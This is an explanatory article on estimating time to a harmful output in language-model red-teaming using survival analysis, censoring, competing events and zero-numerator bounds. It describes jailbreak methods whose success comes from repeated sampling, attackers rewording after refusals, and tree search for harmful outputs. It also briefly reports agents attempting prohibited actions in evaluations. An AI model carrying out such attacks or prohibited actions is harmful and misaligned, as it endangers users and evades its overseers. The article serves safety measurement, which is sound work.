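# Estimating the time to a harmful output when red-team sampling stops early and outcomes compete

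## Repeated sampling, time to harm and incomplete observation

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, so that the developer learns of a weakness before a malicious or unlucky user does. Because the model's output is partly random, the same request can produce nine refusals and then working instructions for a poison. Red-teamers therefore repeat their requests and record when the harm they are looking for first appears. Usually they stop before then because the money runs out, the model closes the conversation, or a different kind of harm appears first.

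Survival analysis is the statistical study of times to events, including events not yet observed. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a diagnosis when many are still alive at the end of the study, and engineers use it to study components that mostly outlast the test. The same methods can estimate the rate of harm, or at least bound it, from a red-team log with many unfinished runs.

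### What a run consists of

An *attempt* is one sampled response to a prompt, or one turn in a conversation. The attempts on one prompt, or in one conversation, make up a *run*. After each attempt, a *judge* labels the output harmful or not. The judge may be a person, another language model or a text-matching rule. A *budget* caps the number of attempts, per run or in total, because sampling and judging both cost money.

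Very large samples show most clearly how much a single response can miss. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 ordinary user prompts. This was feasible because they used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and capped each response at 50 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). They used text patterns to detect seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching into Chinese, as stand-ins for more serious misbehaviour. In 108 of the 140 prompt-behaviour pairs, the behaviour appeared at least 500 times, at rates from about 1 in 10 down to about 1 in 100,000. In the other 32, it appeared fewer than 500 times, so its rate is below roughly 1 in 100,000 and may be zero.

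Ordinary red-teaming uses far fewer samples. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the measured success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) rose as testers sampled more responses per prompt, and that a prompt that looked harmless on one response could prove harmful when several were sampled. It concludes that a moderate number of samples often reveals most of the harmful behaviour that is "practically observable". That may well be right, but the claim depends heavily on the qualifier. A moderate sample is unlikely to reveal a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000, yet a model's users will still encounter it if there are enough of them.

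### Why a rare rate matters

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The service has grown since, and by July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

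Suppose that one message in a million drew a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 messages would produce no harmful answers 99.9% of the time, while 2.5 billion messages a day would produce about 2,500. These figures are only illustrative. A rate measured on one hostile prompt can't be applied directly to all messages, since most users never send anything like that prompt, and converting it to a rate per message requires further assumptions about what people ask. Still, users send far more messages than a test can sample, and for the worst harms a single occurrence may be too many.

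Small rates also seem to be common. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a given query elicits a given behaviour and found many queries where it was below 1% but not zero, including jailbreaks that the model refused on most samples. A report that the model refused a prompt therefore describes only one sample. One way to estimate the underlying probability of a harmful output is to measure how long it takes for the first one to occur.

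### Time to harm, hazard and survival

Number the attempts in a run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The *time to harm* is the index of the first harmful one:

T = min{ j : output j is harmful }

Time here is measured in attempts rather than clock time. If the judge labels three outputs harmless and the fourth harmful, T is 4. If no output would ever be harmful, however long the run, T is infinite by convention.

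T is the time to the first harmful output, so later ones don't count. Reliability engineers make the same distinction. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, uses "failure rate" and "hazard rate" only for the first failures of items that are not repaired. A machine that is repaired and fails again has a repair rate, which is a different quantity. Similarly, a tester who keeps sampling after the first harmful output and counts all the later ones is measuring something other than T.

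Two functions describe how T behaves. The *survival function* S(n) = P(T > n) is the probability that a run gets through n attempts without a harm. The *hazard* h(n) = P(T = n | T ≥ n) is the probability that attempt n is harmful given that none before it was. Imagine 1,000 runs. In 20 of them the first attempt is harmful, so the hazard at attempt 1 is 2%. That leaves 980, and in 49 of those the second attempt is harmful. The hazard at attempt 2 is 49/980, or 5%, because the 20 runs that have already ended no longer count in the denominator. After two attempts 931 runs are still clean, and 0.931 is 0.98 × 0.95. In general

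S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

so anyone who knows the hazard at every attempt can work out the survival function, and the reverse.

Medical and engineering texts mostly treat time as continuous, so the hazard is a rate per hour or per month, which NIST compares to a car's speedometer reading. Here time is counted in whole attempts, so the hazard is a probability.

### Independent attempts with a constant chance

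In the simplest case every attempt has the same probability p of being harmful, and no attempt affects another. This is a fair description of sending one fixed prompt to an unchanged model many times, each time in a fresh conversation. To get through n attempts a run must come up harmless n times, each time with probability 1 − p, so

P(T > n) = (1 − p)^n.

The probability that the first harm occurs on attempt n is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, which is the *geometric distribution*. The hazard at attempt n is this probability divided by (1 − p)^(n−1), the probability of reaching attempt n, so it equals p at every attempt. A long run of harmless attempts therefore does not change the probability of harm on the next one. The mean of T is the sum of P(T > n) over n = 0, 1, 2, …, which is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

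| Chance of harm per attempt (p) | Mean time to harm (1/p) | No harm in 10 attempts | No harm in 100 | No harm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The mean number of attempts to the first harmful output is a poor guide to any single run. When p is 1 in 100, the mean is 100 attempts, but half of all runs produce a harmful output by attempt 69. A tester who plans for only 100 attempts will find no harmful output 37% of the time, and about one run in twenty still has none after 300.

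The geometric model fails when attempts affect each other. In a conversation, the attacker rewords the request after each refusal and the model reads everything that came before, so the hazard can rise or fall from turn to turn. T, the hazard and the survival function keep their meaning, but a single p no longer describes every attempt. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, followed nine models through conversations in which up to eight follow-up messages pressed them to abandon a correct answer. The event was a wrong answer rather than a harm, but the set-up is similar. An abrupt change of subject matter from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard. Greater total drift over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, and Li and colleagues suggest that conversations which survive several shifts have adapted.

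Some of that pattern could arise without any adaptation. Suppose we pool runs from a set of prompts, half with p at 1 in 10 and half with p at 1 in 1,000. The pool's hazard is about 5% at the first attempt but 0.16% by the fiftieth, because nearly all the runs on the higher-p prompts have ended by then. This happens even though no prompt's chance of harm has changed, so a falling hazard in pooled logs is weak evidence that the model gets safer as a run goes on.

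### Runs that end without the harm

So far we have assumed that testers keep sampling until a harmful output occurs. In practice few can, and doctors and engineers faced the same problem long before them.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) uses a study of 305 women with breast cancer, whom doctors followed from surgery until death from the disease or the last contact. Some women were alive at the last contact. If a woman was last seen alive after six years, we know only that her time to death from breast cancer is more than six years. This is called *censoring*. Observation stops before the event, so we have only a lower limit on the time. Censoring also happens when a patient drops out of a trial halfway. Some women in the study died of other causes. These deaths are *competing events*, because the event of interest can no longer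 happen after them.

Suppose an engineer runs 100 fuel pumps for 1,000 hours to learn how soon their seals leak. Pumps still running with sound seals at hour 1,000 are censored observations. A pump whose motor burns out at hour 400 has failed in another way, and its seal will never leak in service.

| | Breast cancer study | Pump test | Red-team run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event of interest | Death from breast cancer | Leaking seal | First harmful output of the type under study |
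| Censoring | The patient leaves, or is alive when the study closes | The test ends with the pump still working | The budget runs out, or the tester abandons the attack |
| Competing event | Death from another cause | The motor burns out | The model closes the conversation, a filter blocks it, or another type of harm ends the run first |

Not all textbooks distinguish competing events from censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, lists "a different event that makes further follow-up impossible" among the causes of censoring, along with loss of contact and the end of the study. NIST likewise advises engineers to treat the time of a failure in another mode as a censoring time, provided the modes are independent. Satagopan and colleagues warn that a competing event, unlike the end of a study, carries information about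 the event of interest. A competing event can also rule out the event of interest, as when the woman died of a stroke and so could no longer die of breast cancer, while the woman who lost contact still may.

Three red-teaming runs, each with a budget of 50 attempts, illustrate the distinction. The first produces a harmful output at attempt 12, so T is 12. The second produces 50 harmless outputs, so its T is above 50, and sampling could continue. In the third, the model ends the conversation after seven harmless turns, so there is no eighth turn to sample. Marking both the second and third runs "safe" hides this difference and attributes to the model alone a result that depends partly on the budget.

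An ordinary refusal, after which the tester can ask again, belongs in neither class. It counts as a harmless attempt, and the run continues. Satagopan and colleagues also use "competing event" for events that only alter the chance of the event of interest, such as preventive removal of the ovaries in a study of ovarian cancer. That wider definition would be unworkable for conversations, where almost any turn alters the chance of harm at the next.

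The reason observation stopped also matters. If the tester sets a budget of 50 attempts beforehand, runs are cut off regardless of how likely they are to produce harm. But a tester who quits whenever the model seems unusually firm removes the runs with the longest times to harm, so the remaining runs no longer represent the full set. The clinical parallel in Clark and colleagues is a patient who withdraws from a trial because the drug is making them ill.

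These problems get worse as models become safer. NIST describes a "paradox of reliability analysis", in which the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability. In NIST's example, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative about the failure rate than a test in which 2 of 1,000 units fail. Red-teaming a well-defended model is like the second test. Nearly every run ends in censoring or a competing event, so the rate the developer reports is based on only a few observed harms.

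### Where the framing came from

NIST traces reliability theory to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. Most work applying its methods to language model outputs dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses various names for them. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts sampled responses until the first unsafe one. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures "time-to-first-jailbreak" by counting whole attack strategies, each up to ten turns long.

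*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the idea within a single response and measures time in tokens. The competing events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one, and a response is censored if it reaches the length limit first. On one competition problem, the same model finished correctly after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, finished wrongly after 3,032 in another, and was still calculating in a third when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

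The hazard depends on what counts as one attempt. A model with a 5% hazard per response and a model with a 5% hazard per ten-turn strategy differ greatly in how well they resist attack, so readers need to know whether a reported hazard is per response or per strategy.

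## Choosing the quantity to estimate and classifying every ending

Two reports can use "harmful-output rate" for different quantities. One published comparison reported success rates against the model Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) traces both numbers to their origin. For the older method, the testers sampled one response per prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled 392, picked the most promising with a scoring model, and counted a success if the judge labelled that one harmful. With 392 responses, even a prompt with a 1% chance of harm per response yields at least one harmful output 98% of the time, so much of the gap may come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this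 to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate its *estimand*. Red-teamers have at least six to choose from.

### Six quantities that pass for a rate

Suppose testers pursue one hostile request in conversations of up to ten turns. At each turn, 2% of the conversations still open produce a harmful output, which ends them, and the model closes another 18%. These percentages stay the same from turn to turn, and no conversation affects another.

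| Quantity | Value here | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm per attempt (the hazard) | 2% per turn | Whether some turns are riskier than others |
| Cumulative incidence per conversation | 8.9% within ten turns | How many harmful conversations to expect from the product as it is |
| Net risk if the model never closed a conversation | 18.3% within ten turns | Whether the model is safe enough without the closing feature |
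| ASR@5, counting whole conversations as attempts | 37% | How many retries to allow one determined attacker |
| Harm in all five of five conversations | 0.0006% | Whether an attack works reliably |
| Any harm in 100 conversations | 99.99% | Whether to deploy, if one occurrence is too many |

Only 80% of the open conversations reach the next turn, so the cumulative incidence over ten turns is the sum 2% + 2% × 0.8 + 2% × 0.8² + … + 2% × 0.8⁹. The net risk, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, is about twice as large because it is calculated as if no conversation closed before the harm could occur. This calculation assumes that the hazard would stay at 2% in the extra turns.

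For a set of prompts, ASR@N also depends on how the risk is spread among them. Suppose one attack has a 10% chance per attempt on every prompt, and another always works on 20% of prompts and never on the rest. The second leads by 20% to 10% at one attempt, but by 15 attempts the first has reached 79% and the second is still at 20%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind against GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly alters the text of the prompt did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM at one attempt and better at 15. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a prompt only if all k attempts succeed, which would favour the second attack in the example at any k. A reader who sees "success over k attempts" therefore needs to know which rule applies.

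A high ASR@N is also weak evidence that an attack is clever. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition clearly accounts for a large part of such scores.

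In deployment, each query i has its own probability p_i of a harmful output. If outputs are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n queries is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Jones and colleagues point out that the few largest p_i often account for much of this risk, so they study the extremes of the distribution. For instance, the 99.99th percentile approximates the risk of the worst of 10,000 queries.

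The chance of at least one harm is close to the expected number of harms only when the expected number is far below one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats the two as approximately equal for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The expected number is then one a day, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some days have two or three harms and others have none.

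### What the clock counts

All six quantities change with the unit of time. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 safety evaluations of agents, which are models that act through software tools. The evaluations used 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. Bouke asks evaluators to fix the unit in advance and use it in every condition.

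The best unit is usually the one that the decision-maker can limit. A provider that caps how often a user may regenerate an answer needs to measure time in samples, while one that caps conversation length needs to measure it in turns. Tokens suit a monitor that can interrupt a response midway. Attack strategies suit someone planning for a given amount of attacker effort, but they are a coarse unit. Talokar and colleagues ran each failed strategy to its ten-turn limit, so a first success at strategy 3 could fall anywhere from turn 21 to turn 30.

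Changing the unit can also change which model looks safer. If two models each produce harm in 1% of responses, but one writes 200 tokens per response and the other 1,000, the first has about five times the second's rate of harm per token.

Testers also need to say which parts of an attempt they repeat. In Feng and colleagues' definition, each attempt has the attacker write a new prompt, the model answer it, and the judge label the answer. A tester who sends one fixed prompt N times repeats just the last two steps and learns only about that prompt.

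### Settling the question before the test

Drug trials have a similar difficulty, since patients may stop the treatment, switch to another or die before doctors can measure the outcome. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline for drug companies and regulators also known as E9(R1), calls these *intercurrent events*, meaning events that occur after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Under the guideline, planners should define the estimand, including how it treats each kind of intercurrent event, before they design the trial and choose the analysis.

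It describes five strategies, which carry over fairly well to a model that can close a conversation:

- *Treatment policy* uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred. This works for an ordinary refusal, after which the tester simply carries on. It fails for a closed conversation, as it does for death, because there is nothing left to measure.
- *While on treatment* asks what happened before the event. Harm before the model closes the conversation is the cumulative incidence.
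- *Hypothetical* asks what would have happened without the event, which gives the net risk.
- *Composite* makes the event part of the outcome. A developer who dislikes needless closings as well as harm could count either as a failure.
- *Principal stratum* restricts the question to cases where the event would not occur, such as conversations that neither the old model nor the new one would close. No log identifies these, because each conversation takes place with only one of the models. ICH warns that the cases that happened to escape the event under each treatment are no substitute, since the two groups may differ.

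Anyone who chooses the hypothetical strategy has to specify the scenario. "If the model had not closed the conversation" could mean that the developer disabled the feature, or that the attacker wrote so mildly that the model had no reason to use it. The risk may be quite different in the two cases.

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) discuss the choice between cumulative incidence and net risk in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. Comparing the cumulative incidence under two treatments gives the *total effect*, which includes any effect through the competing event. Comparing the net risks gives a *direct effect*, which excludes effects through that event.

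Their example is a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer. Of 125 men on a high dose, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 men on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Both groups had 89 deaths, but the treated group had nine fewer from prostate cancer and nine more from other causes. The therapy may have slowed the cancer, or it may have killed some men before the cancer could, and we can't tell which from these counts alone. Young and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a drug prevents all deaths from prostate cancer by immediately killing every patient through heart disease.

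An update that made a model close every conversation at the first message would reduce the harm rate to zero. Young and colleagues recommend reporting the effect on the competing event alongside the effect on the event of interest. For a red-team report, that means giving the rate at which the model closes conversations next to the harm rate.

The direct effect avoids this problem, but it makes sense only if someone could in principle remove the competing event. No one can eliminate death, and Young and colleagues doubt that a study of hospital infections could usefully imagine a world in which no patient ever goes home. Red-teamers can often remove the competing event, because a developer can switch off the feature that closes conversations and run the test again. If they have only the old log, they have to assume something about how the closed conversations would have continued.

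Comparing hazards has the same problem. Suppose a new version closes the most hostile conversations early. The conversations still open at turn 8 are then milder, so the hazard at turn 8 falls even if the new version is no better at resisting any individual request. Young and colleagues conclude that a difference in hazards is not, in general, a causal effect of the treatment.

### Three roles of a refusal

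When testers resample a prompt in fresh conversations, a refusal counts as a harmless attempt and stays in the denominator. Suppose 100 attempts yield 95 refusals, four harmless answers and one harmful answer. The harm rate per attempt is 1%. Dropping the refusals gives 20%, the chance of harm given that the model answers. That rate may be of interest, but it is a poor measure of how often an attacker succeeds. A refusal in the middle of a conversation is also a harmless attempt if the attacker can go on. In the test by Talokar and colleagues, a separate model explained each refusal to the attacker, who used the explanation to rework the next message. Refusals in that test did not end the run, though they could change the hazard at later turns.

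A refusal is a competing event only if it actually ends the conversation. Bouke cites an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task, failed because of a configuration mistake, and tried to give up seven more times. Its run continued, so recording a stop at the first attempt would be wrong.

The same closing becomes censoring if the question is about net risk. Young and colleagues define a censoring event as one that hides an outcome the estimand depends on. We know that a closed conversation will never produce the harm, so closing hides nothing that the cumulative incidence depends on, but it does hide what would have happened if the conversation had continued, which the net risk depends on. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) treats death in both ways, using records of 249,958 admissions to Australian intensive care units. Death is a competing event if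 we ask how many patients return, but it is informative censoring if we ask how soon patients would return if none died, because frail patients are more likely both to die and to need readmission.

If an attacker gives up after a refusal, the run is censored, because the model would still have answered another message. The censoring is probably informative, since attackers tend to quit where the model refuses most firmly. Davidov and colleagues avoid informative censoring by varying the cap on attempts from prompt to prompt but fixing it before sampling begins, so it can't depend on the outputs. If the aim is instead to learn how often attackers of ordinary patience succeed, giving up is part of the behaviour under study, and an abandoned attack counts as a competing event.

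A log that records only "stopped" doesn't have enough information to make any of these distinctions. ICH gives a clinical equivalent, in which a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may really have quit because the drug didn't work.

### Blocks, errors, missing verdicts and exhausted budgets

The table classifies the remaining endings, along with some occurrences that look like endings but aren't. These classifications are for estimating the cumulative incidence of one type of harm.

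| What happened | Could the run continue? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses and the tester may ask again | Yes | Harmless attempt |
| The model refuses and closes the conversation | No | Competing event |
| The tester gives up after refusals | Yes | Censoring, probably informative |
| A filter withholds one output | Yes | Harmless attempt if the question is what reaches the user; otherwise judge the withheld text |
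| A filter ends the conversation | No | Competing event |
| A provider error returns no output | Usually | Not an attempt, so repeat it; if the tester drops the run, censoring |
| An output has no verdict | Yes | Missing data; judge it again or report both possibilities |
| The budget runs out at a cap fixed in advance | Yes | Administrative censoring beyond the cap |
| Another type of harm occurs and sampling stops | No | Competing event |
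| Another type of harm occurs and sampling continues | Yes | Harmless attempt for the harm under study |

Filters need two rows because some withhold a single output and others end the run. Filters also mean that what a model writes can differ from what gets through. In one evaluation that Bouke re-examines, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. A developer who plans to run the same model behind a different filter needs the 82% figure, which describes the model's behaviour in that setting, because the 41% figure also depends on the safeguards.

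Provider errors and missing verdicts fit ICH's definition of missing data, which covers data that would be meaningful for the estimand but were not collected. A time-out caused by a busy server is unrelated to harm, so repeating the request is enough. But some reported errors may actually be filter blocks, and others may be more common on long answers, which are more likely to contain detailed instructions, so testers should keep the error message.

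A missing verdict can make the time to harm, T, uncertain because T depends on the first harmful output. If attempt 3 has no verdict and the first harmful verdict is on attempt 7, T is either 3 or 7. Treating the missing verdict as harmless always picks the later time. Missing verdicts may also be more common for harmful outputs, for instance if the judge is a safety-trained model that refuses to evaluate dangerous text. Outputs that stop at a length limit raise a related problem, since the judge receives only part of the answer.

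Budget exhaustion is the simplest ending, yet testers often fail to record it. In Bouke's audit, 79 of the 102 evaluations did not distinguish it from failure. Whether it counts as censoring depends on the period being asked about. Young and colleagues note that someone who reaches the planned end of a study has complete data for any question about the period up to then. If a conversation reaches a ten-turn cap without harm, its outcome is known for those ten turns and is censored only for questions about turn 11 and beyond.

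### When there is more than one type of harm

Suppose testers look for two harms, instructions for making a weapon and harassment, and stop each conversation at the first instance of either. The two harms then compete, and testers record at most one of them per conversation. A model that harasses people early will seem to give out fewer weapon instructions, because fewer of its conversations last long enough to reach them.

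If testers continue after the first harm, they can record a separate time for each type of harm that occurs. One conversation can have harassment at turn 3 and weapon instructions at turn 8. With fresh samples of a fixed prompt, continuing only requires more samples. In a conversation, the harassment stays in the model's context and may change later turns, so the estimate for one type of harm includes any effect of earlier harms of other types.

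Sometimes only one of two competing outcomes rules out the other. Young and colleagues mention cancer diagnosis and death, where death rules out a later diagnosis but a diagnosis does not rule out death. The same would be true if a provider suspended an account after weapon instructions but not after harassment.

### A log of 1,000 conversations

As an example, an invented log contains 1,000 conversations, each with a cap of ten turns fixed in advance. Testers stopped a conversation at the first harm of either type, and the model could end a conversation by refusing.

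| Ending | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Harm A | 13 |
| Harm B | 25 |
| Terminating refusal | 636 |
| Reached turn 10 with no harm or closing | 326 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The conversations contain about 6,357 turns in all, counting the turn on which each one ended. Nobody gave up early, and every output has a verdict, which is tidier than most real logs. A developer might put at least six questions about harm A to it:

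1. How likely is harm A at any one turn, while the conversation is still open?
2. What share of conversations produce harm A within ten turns, with the model and the stopping rule as they were?
3. What would that share be if the model could not close conversations? The 636 refusals then become censored observations.
4. What would it be if testers had carried on after harm B? That censors the 25 conversations that ended in harm B.
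5. How much would the risk grow with a cap of 20 turns? For this, the 326 conversations that reached turn 10 are censored.
6. How likely is at least one case of harm A in a million conversations with real users, whose requests may look nothing like the testers'?

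## Estimating a rate when the budget is the only limit

In the simplest red-team log, no other outcome competes with the harm and testers never give up early, so every run ends either at its first harmful output or at a cap the testers fixed in advance. Even in this case, an obvious calculation can be wrong by a factor of 20.

### Dividing harms by attempts

Suppose testers have 1,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful output at every attempt. They sample each prompt up to 100 times and stop at the first harmful output. About 95 runs end in a harmful output, because 1 − 0.999^100 is 9.5%, and the other 905 reach the 100-attempt limit.

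The true mean time to harm is 1,000 attempts, but the average over the 95 runs that ended in harm is only about 50. Runs stop at 100 attempts, and when harm is rare, its first occurrence is about equally likely at any attempt up to that cap. The average is therefore near half the cap, almost regardless of the rate, and would still be about 50 if the chance of harm were 1 in 10,000. Counting the 905 clean runs as if they had produced harm at attempt 100 raises the average to about 95, still far below the true mean.

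A better calculation uses every attempt, including those in runs that never produced a harm. In the geometric model, a run with its first harm at attempt t has probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, and a run that reaches its cap c without harm has probability (1 − p)^c. With d harms and M attempts in the whole log, the product over all runs is

L(p) = p^d × (1 − p)^(M−d).

This is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed log for a given p. Its logarithm has slope d/p − (M − d)/(1 − p), which is zero at

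p̂ = d/M.

The value of p that makes the log most probable is the number of harms divided by the number of attempts, or *events over exposure*. In the example, the clean runs contribute 90,500 attempts and the runs that ended in harm contribute about 4,700. Dividing 95 harms by 95,200 attempts gives about 0.001, which matches the true rate. The mean time to harm is the inverse, about 1,000 attempts.

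M has to be the number of attempts made, not the number budgeted. If each attempt had a 5% chance of harm, nearly all the runs would end early, after about 19,900 attempts in total. Dividing the 994 harms by the 100,000 budgeted attempts would give 1% instead of 5%.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of harms. With d harms, the standard error is roughly 1/√d of the estimate, or about 10% with 95 harms. With very few harms, the estimate tends to be too high. If testers sampled one prompt until its first harm, at attempt T, and estimated its harm rate p as 1/T, the estimates would average about 0.007 when the true p was 0.001, because an occasional early harm gives a very large value. If prompts differ in risk, d/M gives more weight to the safer ones, because they use up more of the attempts.

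### When no output is harmful

If no output is harmful, d/M is zero, which is a poor estimate for a behaviour that may simply be rare. Testers can still work out how high the rate could plausibly be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, do this for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean attempts, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

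p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this, n attempts would have produced at least one harmful output more than 95% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations.

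| Clean attempts | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The formula also gives the number of trials needed to support a given claim. Carter and Woolson's example is a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below one in a million takes about 3 million attempts without a harmful output.

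The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends this reasoning to any number of harms. For x harms in n attempts, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which the chance of x or more harms is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of x or fewer is 2.5%. One harm in 3,000 attempts gives an estimate of 0.00033 and an interval from 0.000008 to 0.0019. With no harms, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n, because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. Readers comparing two reports should check whether each uses the one-sided or two-sided limit.

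The interval is exact only if the number of attempts, n, is fixed in advance, but stopping at the first harm makes n random. In the example of 1,000 prompts, testers can avoid this problem by treating each run as one trial. They calculate the interval for 95 harmful runs out of 1,000 and convert it to a rate per attempt, which gives 0.0008 to 0.0012.

An upper bound is a poor estimate of a rate. Suppose an old model produced 24 harms in 30,000 attempts, a rate of 0.0008, and a new one produced none in 3,000. A developer who uses the new model's upper bound of 0.001 as its rate will keep the old model. But a model with the old rate would produce no harms in 3,000 attempts only 9% of the time, so the new one is probably safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative figures can lead to bad decisions in this way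 when they are used in further calculations. They recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a stated prior judgement about the rate and carries the full range of uncertainty into the decision. This requires a defensible prior, which may not exist for a new kind of attack.

### Where the attempts came from

These bounds assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to cause harm. How the testers obtained 3,000 clean attempts determines whether those attempts justify a bound of 0.001, and which rate the bound applies to.

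If the 3,000 outputs are fresh samples of one prompt, the bound applies to that prompt and the sampling settings used. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). They found no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

If 3,000 attempts produce no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 0.1% per attempt. This bound applies to the average rate in the population of prompts if each attempt uses a different prompt drawn at random. Sampling 30 prompts 100 times each gives much weaker evidence about that population. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. A random set of 30 prompts misses all the harmful ones 74% of the time, and the testers then report that the rate is below 0.1% when it is really 1%.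 Treating each prompt as one trial avoids this error, but it shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 9.5% of prompts produce harm within 100 attempts.

A bound computed from hand-picked prompts covers only those prompts, because they are not a random sample. University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* instead specifies a distribution of conversations and samples from it. A second model judges the responses, and the results are used to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic response. The interval is valid for the specified distribution, and applying it to real users assumes that their conversations are similar.

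Finding zero harmful outputs also depends on how carefully someone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a judge misses half of all harmful outputs, the upper bound on their rate after zero detections in 3,000 attempts is about 0.002.

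### A certain lower bound for one prompt

If sampling finds no harm, the lower limit on p is zero, so we can't tell whether harmful outputs are rare or impossible. Nazeri and colleagues get round this by using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone who can read these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a harmful output to get its exact probability. The sum over different harmful outputs is a lower bound on p. Given the judge's labels, this bound holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

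Harmful outputs that are likely enough to matter are hard to find. The algorithm builds a tree of partial outputs and repeatedly extends the most promising branch, favouring branches that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those from examples of harmful answers. Once the judge labels a partial output harmful, the algorithm counts every continuation as harmful and adds the probability of the whole branch to the lower bound. If the search is poor, the bound is less useful but still valid.

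In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct a hostile prompt about explosives and allowed 1,000 tokens of computation. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful outputs, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was zero to about 5%. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 6 in 10 million at the most favourable setting. Together, the two results place the rate between about 1 in 1.7 million and 1 in 20.

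That range is very wide, partly because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 70 sampled responses. More sampling would soon lower the upper limit. But if the true rate is near the lower limit, testers would need more than a million responses on average to see one harmful output, whereas the search found harmful outputs within its small budget. With a different prompt and Microsoft's Phi-4, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. That bound proves the output is possible but has little practical value.

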